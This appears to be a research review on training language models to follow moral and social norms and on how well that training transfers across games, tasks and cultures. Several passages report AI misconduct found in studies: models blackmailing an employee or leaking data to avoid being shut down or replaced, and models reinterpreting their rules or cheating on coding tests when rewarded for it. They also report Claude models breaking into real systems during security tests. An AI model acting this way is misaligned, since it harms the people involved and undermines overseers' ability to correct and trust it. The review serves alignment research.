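- **Utilitarian** (based on the total good): the model's points plus the other player's.
- **Combined:** the model's own points, minus 3 for defecting if the other player cooperated in the previous round.

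Any answer other than the two permitted names earned −6. The model was always prompted to get the highest score, so the moral rewards had to train it to act against the literal request.

Training on moral rewards worked within the prisoner's dilemma. The model trained on the game reward learned to defect, the deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The model trained on the combined reward cooperated about half the time but learned not to defect against cooperators. When Tennant and colleagues switched a selfish model to a purely moral reward halfway through training, it partly unlearned its selfishness.

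They then tested the models in the same game and four new ones, against an opponent that chose at random. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4". Their measure, moral regret, is the highest moral reward possible in a game minus the moral reward the model received. The utilitarian reward depends on the sum of both players' points. The last two columns below are calculated from the payoffs.

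| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the model always cooperates | Average if the model always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in all five games. This was a serious mistake in Defective Coordination, where each player earns 4 points if both "defect" and only 1 if both cooperate. Always cooperating produces an average total of 1 point per round, while always defecting would produce 4. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperating was always best in training, or that it may be unable to take the other player's previous move into account.

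The mistake could not have shown up in the other three new games. Against a random opponent, always cooperating is at least as good as always defecting in each of them, so a model that maximises the total would look the same as one that just cooperates. The differences in regret are also weak evidence about transfer. Constant cooperation falls short of the highest total in each game by 10% in Chicken, 17% in the prisoner's dilemma, 31% in Stag Hunt, 50% in Bach or Stravinsky and 88% in Defective Coordination. Tennant and colleagues found the same broad pattern, with lower regret in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and higher regret in the other three games. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, no strategy could have done better than constant cooperation against this opponent.

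An office robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it is rewarded for the total time everyone saves, and giving way always saves the most time in the office. The robot may learn simply to give way, and it would keep giving way in the hospital while a queue of beds builds up behind it.

The deontological model transferred better by its own standard. It had very little regret in any of the games, which shows that it kept to its norm. It almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated, and mostly defected against one who had just defected. In Defective Coordination, though, the norm hurts both players, because they earn most when both "defect" and a random opponent's last move doesn't predict its next one. A model that always copied its opponent's last move would produce an average total of 2.5 there, more than the utilitarian model's 1 but less than the 4 it could have produced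 by ignoring the norm.

### Swapping the names of the actions

Tennant and colleagues also ran the test with the original action names but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperating. The selfish model then looked very moral, and the morally trained models looked worse. The selfish model had learned to choose "action2" and kept choosing it even after the payoffs attached to it changed.

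The new names in the main test don't fully solve this problem. "Action3" comes before "action4" and always meant cooperating, just as "action1" had in training. When the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish model again appeared more cooperative than the moral ones. They acknowledge that a model may have learned the relative order of the two names. If so, part of the apparent transfer to new games is a habit of choosing the first action. That habit can't fully explain the behavior of the deontological model, which responded to the other player's moves. But a model that mostly copied the other player's last move would produce much the same results, so the deontological model may not have learned anything about fairness.

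In another test, the prompt gave no payoffs, and the model had to choose between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean alone. The morally trained models still leaned towards helping, but their choices were closer to random.

### From games to other kinds of task

*Pedagogical Games* reports transfer between much less similar settings. A language model trained only on numerical games with several players and no moral language then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content. This happened only when the training games were repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a shared pot, and their complexity matched the model's ability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not have this effect.

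The 35% figure is the best case and, as with the text adventures, is hard to judge without knowing how much of the task the agents completed. The contrast between the two types of game is still informative because the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat is a two-player game of reciprocity.

*You Only Align Once* (2026) found a large effect after training models by example instead of by reward. The models learned to cooperate in one game and then moved to Sugarscape, a simulated world. *Alignment Propagation*, by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, describes the same two environments as a social dilemma in which players discuss their choices as a group and a world where agents compete for resources and negotiate in pairs. In Sugarscape, 100 trained and 100 untrained agents received the same prompt telling them to exploit others. Trades succeeded 91.5% of the time among the trained agents and 21.6%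 among the untrained ones. However, both environments reward reaching agreement with a partner, so they are more alike than number games and unrelated tasks are.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that training on the prisoner's dilemma can make moral judgement worse. Singh used larger versions of Gemma 2, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. One moral reward added Tennant and colleagues' judgement of the action to the game points. Another added a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a separate language model, for the Gemma model's moral reasoning. The test had 200 questions from ETHICS, the collection of moral judgements that Hendrycks and colleagues drew on, and 30 short stories with four choices each. The story score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

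| Training | ETHICS accuracy, 27B | Story score, 27B | ETHICS accuracy, 9B | Story score, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.048 | 81.0% | 0.050 |
| Game points only | 77.5% | 0.046 | 81.0% | 0.083 |
| Points and moral action | 66.5% | 0.035 | 83.0% | 0.072 |
| Points and moral reasoning | 66.5% | 0.032 | 83.5% | 0.067 |

In the larger model, both moral rewards cut accuracy on ETHICS by 11.5 points while the story score improved slightly. The smaller model showed the opposite pattern. With only 30 stories, the differences in story score could easily be chance. The drop on ETHICS is less likely to be, and Singh traced it to changed yes-or-no answers, not garbled output.

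The larger model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so a reward for moral actions had little to correct. Training could therefore change the model's judgements without teaching it much about cooperation.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the choice

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, argue that Tennant and colleagues' tests were too similar to the training to show that the model had generalised. They also object that the training targeted the model's choices and ignored its reasoning. The same objection applies to *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which trained models on examples computed from a formula for a rational or a moral player. That study's own results give the objection some support, because the trained models sometimes chose actions that didn't fit their stated beliefs about the other player.

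An and Du used written dilemmas instead of games. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled which option each of three moral frameworks favours. In this case, utilitarianism favoured killing him, while deontology and virtue ethics (doing what a person of good character would do) favoured refusing.

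They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on one framework at a time. Choosing the framework's option earned 3 points, choosing the other option lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. Each word typical of the framework's reasoning added 0.3 points, with this bonus capped at 2. Choosing the other option could therefore earn at most 1 point, less than the 3 points for choosing the framework's option without any bonus.

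Training used 119 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed, and testing used 50 others. The test prompt didn't mention any framework. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue ethics score started at 0.586, and training on virtue ethics only lowered it. The scores come from a formula that makes the three add up to 1 and can exaggerate small leads, so they are not percentages of correct choices. An and Du also picked the best version of each model by its score on the test dilemmas, which inflates the reported scores. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

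The criticism of Tennant and colleagues applies to this experiment too. The training and test dilemmas came from one collection, in one format, with answers from one language model. The order of the options may also be a misleading cue. In the evaluation data, the first option was the deontological answer in 74.7% of dilemmas and the utilitarian answer in 58.5%. Only dilemmas where the two frameworks disagree can produce this gap, and An and Du classed about a quarter of their dilemmas as disagreements. If that share holds in the evaluation data, the second option was the utilitarian answer in at least 64% of the disagreements. Unless the options were shuffled in the prompts, a model could have raised its score considerably by favouring the second one.

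The experiment also doesn't show that rewarding the reasoning helped, because it has no comparison with a model rewarded only for its choices. Singh made this kind of comparison, and the two moral rewards gave nearly identical results. Rewarding particular words is also a weak test of whether rewarding reasoning helps, since a model can learn the vocabulary of duty without reasoning from duties.

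### How training transfers between tasks in general

Agents trained on ordinary tasks also have difficulty generalizing. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. Success in the training environment rose by an average of about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other environments, it rose by only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

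These averages are small, but individual results varied widely. Training on questions that required a search engine raised the larger model's success at online shopping from 28.6% to 47.1%, apparently because both tasks require good search queries. Training in BabyAI, a grid world, lowered its shopping success to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on this list, which the shop doesn't provide. Training on all five environments together gave consistently strong results but left no unfamiliar environment in which to test the model.

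Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, mostly found that training agents in one setting made them worse in others. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks, its success on those tasks rose by 47 points, but its success at online shopping fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. The model had learned to shop in a short round of training just beforehand, so some of the drop may be ordinary forgetting.

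Adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the household episodes limited the fall in shopping success to 23.8%. Step-by-step reasoning mattered even more. A model that trained and acted without it was slightly better at household tasks (77% against 73%) but succeeded at shopping only 0.8% of the time. Reasoning did not give this advantage in every pair of environments.

Liu and colleagues found better transfer from environments that gave the agent more information to process and required longer plans. They compared only four environments, so the correlation is weak evidence, although the experiment with irrelevant details supports the link between information and transfer. Realism didn't explain which environments transferred best. Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other skills better than the household simulation did.

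### Why some training carries over

The best-supported explanation is that training transfers when the intended rule and simpler rules call for different behaviour during training. In Tennant and colleagues' training game, maximising the total, always cooperating and always choosing "action1" led to the same behaviour. Adding the game Defective Coordination to training would separate them. If both games appeared equally often and the opponent played at random, a model that always cooperates would average (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points of utilitarian reward, compared with 3.5 for one that always defects and (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 for one that reads the payoffs before choosing. Shuffling the names and order of the actions would remove the advantage of always choosing the first one. Tennant and colleagues propose training on other payoffs as future work, so we can only guess whether the resulting model would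 also behave well outside such games.

The same explanation might account for the advantage of public goods games, though this is conjecture. In a two-player game, a model can often earn the moral reward by copying the other player's last move. With three or more players, it has no single move to copy, so it may have to learn something about how its choice affects the group.

Game difficulty probably matters too. A model learns little from a game if it already cooperates in 95% of rounds, and a model that can't follow the game is likely to fall back on the names of the actions. This would fit the finding in *Pedagogical Games* that complexity has to match ability, but Singh's results come from different games and models, so they can't confirm it.

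How reasoning affects transfer is less clear. Tennant and colleagues' models had to answer without reasoning, which should have hurt transfer, judging by Liu and colleagues' evidence. But allowing a model to reason is different from rewarding what it writes, and Singh's comparison concerns only the reward. Training one model on the same moral game with and without reasoning would help settle this.

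Even a model that had correctly learned the utilitarian goal would need to know what each choice is worth to everyone affected. The games give these values in the prompt, but a robot in a hospital corridor can't see how a minute's delay would affect the patient a nurse is going to. It can see whether the nurse gave way to it a moment ago, which is all it needs to know to follow the deontological norm. That norm is therefore easier to apply in a new setting, but the utilitarian goal would be more useful for recognizing when the norm no longer serves a purpose.

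## Training on the reasons for norms compared with training on behaviour

A model has to know a norm's purpose to recognise when the norm has stopped serving it. Suppose the office staff keep a metre away from anyone walking so that nobody gets knocked over, and the robot learns to do the same. In the hospital, a patient who is learning to walk again after an operation loses her balance and reaches for the robot. If the robot has learned only the behaviour, it backs away and she falls, whereas a robot that has learned the reason stays where it is and lets her hold on.

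Some researchers expect that, in general, a model that has learned a norm's rationale will act rightly when the usual behaviour no longer serves that rationale, unlike a model trained only on the behaviour. But knowing the rationale isn't enough, because the robot also has to work out that backing away will cause a fall, and the rationale has to override a habit that training has reinforced many times. A language model might correctly explain why people keep their distance and still back away.

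A rationale can also extend a norm. If the one-metre distance is meant to prevent falls, it is too little for someone on crutches on a wet floor, and the robot should leave more room even though it was never shown how. The main experiments with language models mostly test this kind of extension. They put a model in an unfamiliar situation where the rule and the reason for it require the same conduct, and count how often the model behaves well. The falling patient is a harder case because the robot has to break the rule to achieve its purpose.

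In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, an early related method that trains a model to consider written rules in its reasoning before it answers. An and Du also targeted reasoning with a bonus for moral vocabulary. More recent experiments put the reasons for norms into the training data.

### The same refusals with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure in Anthropic's Claude models. In one fictional scenario, Claude handles a company's email and learns that the company is about to wipe Claude and that the employee in charge is having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. Two other scenarios gave Claude a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Across the three scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

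The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant still refused, but it discussed the ethics of the choice more often. In a separate dataset, the user faced the dilemma and asked for advice on a situation where breaking a norm or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal.

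| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that more often discuss the ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of such refusals | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the closest result here to a direct comparison of training on reasons with training on behaviour, because the assistant refuses in both datasets. The comparison is still imperfect, because the 3% comes from the best of several sets of instructions, and the instructions may have changed other things besides the amount of ethical discussion.

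The plain refusals may instead have done so little because the model that wrote them passed on its own tendency to blackmail. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing bad examples from training data often works surprisingly badly. They traced blackmail in a version of Google's Gemini largely to behaviour that carried over from the teacher, the model that wrote the training examples. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove the blackmail, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. The plain refusals in the Claude experiment came from Claude, which itself sometimes blackmailed people. If that tendency carried over despite the filter, the extra instructions may have helped by making the teacher behave like a different model, but nobody has tested this.

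The advice data's 1% result is more impressive than it first appears because the data is so unlike the test. In training, Claude advises a person who has a dilemma, whereas in the test Claude has the dilemma itself and can act on it. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on near copies of the test did not reduce misconduct in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The 85-million-token set already contained ethical discussion, so broad improvement seems to depend on the situations in which reasons are given as well as the reasons themselves.

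The quality of the advice mattered even more. Claude drafted each answer under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why, and then rewrote the draft while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Training on the original drafts left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than no training. Those drafts also gave advice about ethical dilemmas and presumably included reasons, so the reasons must be good, or at least fit the constitution, for the training to work well.

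### Reasons before behaviour

Language models first learn to predict large amounts of ordinary text, and later train on conversations that demonstrate the desired behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage in between, in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec, the developer's written description of how it should behave. The documents discuss what the spec requires and why, and read like ordinary text rather than chats. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues start their version with a short description of a rule or motivation, generate documents of many types for many audiences, and mix these with an equal amount of ordinary text.

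In their clearest experiment, Li and colleagues first trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents about an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the conversations were the same, the documents must have caused the difference, which held up over four repeats of the training.

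At least for cheese preferences, a written reason can resolve the kind of ambiguity found in the two-door corridor, which more recordings from the same building could not resolve. A stricter test would be a shop where Brie costs less than cream cheese. If affordability governs the first copy's preference, that copy should choose the Brie, even though this contradicts all of its training conversations.

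Li and colleagues also tested the method on an agent that handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Their spec explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on documents and then on simple conversations cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. A method based on deliberative alignment, which used conversations with written reasoning but no documents, left misbehaviour at 48% and 14%. With far more conversations, though, it matched the first method on the second model, and both brought misbehaviour so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them.

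Kutasov and colleagues got a similar but smaller effect with documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories describe the characters' decisions as well as their actions, and the researchers did not tailor them to the test scenarios. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the 65% can't be compared with the earlier 22% because this experiment started from a different model. The benefit of the documents survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless conduct, which the documents also recommended.

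Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one broke them down into many subrules, at the same length as the explanations. Both longer specs led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules, but explanations were not clearly better than subrules overall. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify harm. The rate of this failure fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations in one model, and from 6% to 2% and 0% in the other.

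### Undemonstrated rules and conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues built a fictional port so that they could control which rules a model saw. The model assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a seven-clause charter that shares out the work by fixed rules regardless of cost, or by picking the cheapest crew. The models trained on documents about all seven clauses, then on example decisions that needed only five. They learned those five perfectly, but so did models trained without the documents. On the two clauses without examples, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 (27 billion).

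Even these gains depended partly on examples. They shrank in both models when the researchers replaced documents that showed the two clauses in use with documents that only described them. In a second setting, which used an invented version of Python, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell as the models trained on examples of the other rules.

These results are discouraging for teaching a robot a hospital's rules by giving it the staff handbook, but they are weaker evidence about teaching it the reasons for those rules. The charter breaks ties between crews by the days since their last run, then by how many runs they have deferred, then by their rank in a registry. Someone who fully understood that the purpose was to share work fairly could not deduce that order. Nor could a programmer deduce from any purpose that every line of the invented Python ends with two semicolons. So the experiments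 mostly measure whether a model applies rules it has been told about, which is a different skill from applying a purpose it has understood.

The effect of conflicting examples is harder to dismiss. Baines and colleagues used 8,192 example decisions in which the cheapest crew was also the correct choice under the charter. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it in 90% of the cases where the charter and the lowest price conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that followed price against the charter, compliance dropped to 13%. In the reverse experiment, which used documents about profit, having 2% of the examples favour the charter lowered profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

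A likely explanation is that the other 8,028 examples fit both motives. Choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 decisions, while following the charter fits only 98% of them, so training on the examples slightly favours price. The documents did not outweigh that preference. Recordings of real people will rarely contain fewer violations than this. If one delivery in fifty shows a hurried porter pushing past a patient, a model trained on the recordings could learn to put speed first, despite the handbook's explanation of why patients come first.

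The change was also hard to notice. In conversation, the model trained on the conflicting examples showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter as the model trained without them. In work tasks, however, it was more likely to abandon the charter when following it required a greater sacrifice.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports that training on documents about AI behaviour has less effect on tasks further from the documents' subject matter. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that act well, and another copy on documents about AIs that act badly. They then trained both on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding. The copies differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. They showed no consistent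 difference in chats, and on agent tasks neither differed significantly from a model trained without such documents.

This does not contradict the results with Qwen, because OpenAI left out safety training and so had no demonstrations of good conduct to combine with the documents. In experiments that Li and colleagues published two months later, training on documents alone also worked far less well than combining them with demonstrations. But on the chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs did as well as or better than no documents, and on one test they did better than documents about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI suggests that any text on the topic may make alignment more salient to the model. That could contribute to the fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%, which was measured against a model that had not been trained on the documents. The cheese experiment avoids this problem because it compares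 two sets of documents that give different reasons.

### Rewards for breaking the rules

A deployed agent may keep training after it has learned its norms, and its task reward may reinforce breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether learning reasons for the norms helps a model keep them during such training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on one of three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules against causing harm and against gaming evaluations. One constitution gave no reasons. Another stated that the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them. The third derived the other rules from the rule of favouring America. For instance, it forbade helping with serious harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

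The training combined documents, example answers and a reward for following the constitution, and the models adopted the preferences they were taught. When the researchers asked the models to explain a choice, the second cited its constitution and the third cited American outcomes. All three models behaved similarly.

The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been reworded as mathematics problems. In the original gpt-oss-20b, the share of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. The models with constitutions had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. Which reasons they had learned made no consistent difference. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and the models learned to cheat whether their rules were justified by American interests or only by the constitution's authority.

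The constitutions did change the models' written reasoning. The models with constitutions argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade is only a small weapon. The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. So the models with constitutions had learned to read their rules narrowly rather than forgotten them, and the model with a rationale did this about as often as the others.

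This result appears to conflict with the finding that explanations stop models from reinterpreting their rules, but the two experiments differ in whether reinterpretation could earn a reward. Li and colleagues counted reinterpretations in fixed tests after training, when no reward depended on them. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers throughout training, and reinterpreting the rules to allow such answers is one way to earn that reward. Explanations may well correct accidental misreadings but fail to prevent misreadings that training rewards.

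American interests are also a poor reason for refusing to help someone make a weapon. They don't help a model decide which requests are dangerous, and helping with a request that nobody will ever hear about doesn't damage America's reputation. Later training often weakened the preference for America as well as the rules it was meant to support. A reason based on harm to the people who would get hurt might protect the rules better. The study did not include one, and because it ran constitution training only once for each version, it could have missed a modest difference. It does establish that attaching an arbitrary reason to a rule gives little protection.

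### Whether the stated reason drives the behaviour

The cheese experiment remains the best evidence that the content of a reason can change what a model does. In other experiments, what models said often didn't match what they did. The port dispatcher endorsed the charter but hired the cheapest crew. In a version of that experiment with reinforcement learning and visible reasoning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing the cheapest crew.

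Kutasov and colleagues report a more hopeful result, that the experimental models with better answers to open questions about the constitution also did better on the blackmail test. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved both scores without one causing the other. The researchers also noticed that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. It had learned a description of Claude's values without fully adopting them.

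Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a questionable way to find out why it acted as it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists motivated reasoning among the causes of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The method may also be getting less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

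Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, also judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement came seven months after Anthropic's report on teaching Claude reasons, but it is better read as a comment on alignment training in general than as a retraction. The earlier report also describes plenty of training that failed to generalize, including training on 30 million tokens of refusals. Still, Lindsey's judgement would be hard to explain if teaching reasons had solved the problem.

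Norms may transfer widely even without training on the reasons for them. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training. Kutasov and colleagues also got faster improvement on their test scenarios just by adding varied instructions and unused tools to ordinary safety training. Some of the apparent effect of reasons could come from variety, since explanations and stories also make the training data more varied.

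An experiment on the hospital robot could separate these. One copy of a model would first train on documents explaining that the robot keeps a metre away to prevent falls, and another copy on equally varied documents explaining that it does so to prevent infection. Both would then train on the same demonstrations of keeping that distance. The test would present each copy with a patient who stumbles and reaches out, a situation that none of the demonstrations covered. If reasons drive behaviour, the first copy will stay put and the second will be more likely to back away. Repeating the experiment with a few contrary demonstrations mixed in would show how much they weaken the effect of the reason.

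Someone would still have to supply the right reason. One nurse may keep her distance to prevent falls, another to prevent infection, and a third because everyone else does. A robot that learned the wrong reason would make mistakes in exactly the cases where knowing the reason was supposed to help.

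## Data from people: how norms vary by setting and culture

The same act can be expected or break a norm, depending on the setting and the person's role. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 155,000 norms that depend on the situation, gives the example of drinking coffee. A customer who drinks it in a café is doing what everyone expects, but a barista who drinks it on duty is breaking a norm, and so is a child in a classroom.

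### One act in many situations

Ziems and colleagues gave workers in the United States a setting and a behaviour, and asked them when people would find the behaviour expected, acceptable or unexpected. For example, dancing in a hospital waiting room is acceptable for a young child but unexpected for an adult visiting a dying relative.

Judging each detail of a situation separately doesn't always show whether an action is acceptable. It is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, and fine to drink soda while working, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while working. A norm model could similarly judge behavior correctly in hospitals and on night shifts but misjudge it in hospitals at night.

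Workers most often gave conditions about the person's role or attributes, such as age. A corridor robot would therefore need to tell a surgeon from a visitor as well as an office from a ward. But the collection probably exaggerates how unstable norms are, because the researchers asked for circumstances that change the verdict and paid a bonus for each extra condition. The data show that the verdict on a great many acts can change, but they don't measure how often it does on an ordinary day.

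A classifier trained on some pairs of setting and behaviour correctly labelled 75.4% of norms for pairs it hadn't been trained on. Some of its errors may reflect disagreement between people, since independent raters judged only about 55% of the human-written entries fully correct. One worker wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, but another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected.

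First training a model on NormBank also raised its accuracy on a separate set of moral dilemmas from 64.3% to 71.1%. But first training it on questions about people's motives and feelings raised accuracy to 70.9%, which means little of the gain came from the norms themselves.

### Norms in first-person video

Written descriptions leave out much of what a robot has to notice for itself. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) built *EgoNormia*, a set of 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on videos filmed by people wearing cameras. A model has to choose both the best action and the best reason for it. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud. Keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping, much as it does when a patient stumbles towards a robot. The best answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there.

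People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7% with the video and 22.1% without it. Always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%. In a sample of 100 questions, more than 70% of the models' errors were about norms, and fewer than a quarter were about what the video showed.

The human score is high partly because two people had to agree on each answer and the researchers settled any disagreements. All the annotators were from the United States. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

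Models' scores depend a lot on how hard the norms are. GPT-4o scored 39.8% on EgoNormia. But *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that it scored 98.75% on written stories and 92.5% on images in a test of five fairly simple norms. Models did worse on metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms.

*EgoGapBench* (2026) found that when an added answer option described something that happens in the video, models often chose it and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action did not have this effect. A robot with this weakness might copy the nearest nurse, even though nurses are allowed to do many things that robots are not.

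GPT-4o did better when it was given examples from similar situations. Its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when each new question came with the five most relevant solved questions, compared with 41.3% when the solved questions were chosen at random. Rezaei and colleagues also tried this on videos from a robot's viewpoint, but they used only 11 questions, of which GPT-4o got five right and people eight.

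### Differences between countries

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of everyday norms, which asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for behaviour in familiar situations. Societies with a more individualistic morality were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but *less* permissive about behaviour that people thought would have bad consequences in a particular situation. An engineer therefore can't adapt a norm reward to a new country by making every penalty milder or harsher.

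Norms also change over time within a society. In data collected twenty years apart, people became more permissive in general but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A norm model trained on old text could be out of date even in the country where the text was written.

Moral judgements about life and death vary too. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked website visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail and someone is bound to die. They collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's.

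Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by respondents' answers and found a western, an eastern and a southern cluster. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in the southern one. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference, and none of them reversed a preference. The respondents chose to visit the website, though, so they may not represent their countries.

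### Testing language models on local etiquette

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can apply what they have read about many cultures. It has about 2,600 short stories based on etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. In Egypt this is a mistake, because leaving a little food signals abundance and appreciation. The model has to say whether the act is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. Along with the story, it gets the relevant rule, or the country with a general value such as appreciation for the host, or only the country.

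The best models of the time scored up to 87.6% when given the rule, compared with 95.6% for people, but only 51–56% when given the country alone. When given the country and the value, the stronger models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic countries. In a small test, graduate students from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6% on stories from their own countries when given the value.

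*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the low scores for the country alone are misleading. In three stories out of ten, the attached rule has nothing to do with what happens, so the correct answer is "neither". A model given only the country isn't given the rule, so it can't detect that the rule is irrelevant. The table separates these stories from the other 1,818, using figures calculated from the published results for two recent models. Always answering "acceptable" would be right for 52% of the 1,818.

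| Information given | Gemini 3.8 Flash, all stories | Gemini 3.8 Flash, rule relevant | GPT-5.6 Luna, all stories | GPT-5.6 Luna, rule relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 65.3% | 93.9% | 55.9% | 80.0% |
| Country and value | 71.5% | 96.5% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
| Rule | 92.8% | 96.6% | 89.5% | 97.3% |

Given only a country's name, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right about almost 94% of the stories it had a fair chance of judging. It has therefore learned a good deal about local etiquette, at least the dominant customs recorded in an English-language reference work. GPT-5.6 Luna erred mostly by accepting violations. Singh and colleagues also found no clear sign that the seven models they tested did better on some cultural regions than on others.

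In every new building, a robot has to decide whether a rule applies, which is a separate question from whether the rule has been followed. Five small models often confused the two. Even when given the rule, they were on average 38 percentage points more likely to call it irrelevant when the character had broken it than when the character had followed it. The two larger models did not show this tendency. A delivery robot running a small model might therefore conclude that a hospital rule doesn't apply to it just when it is about to break the rule.

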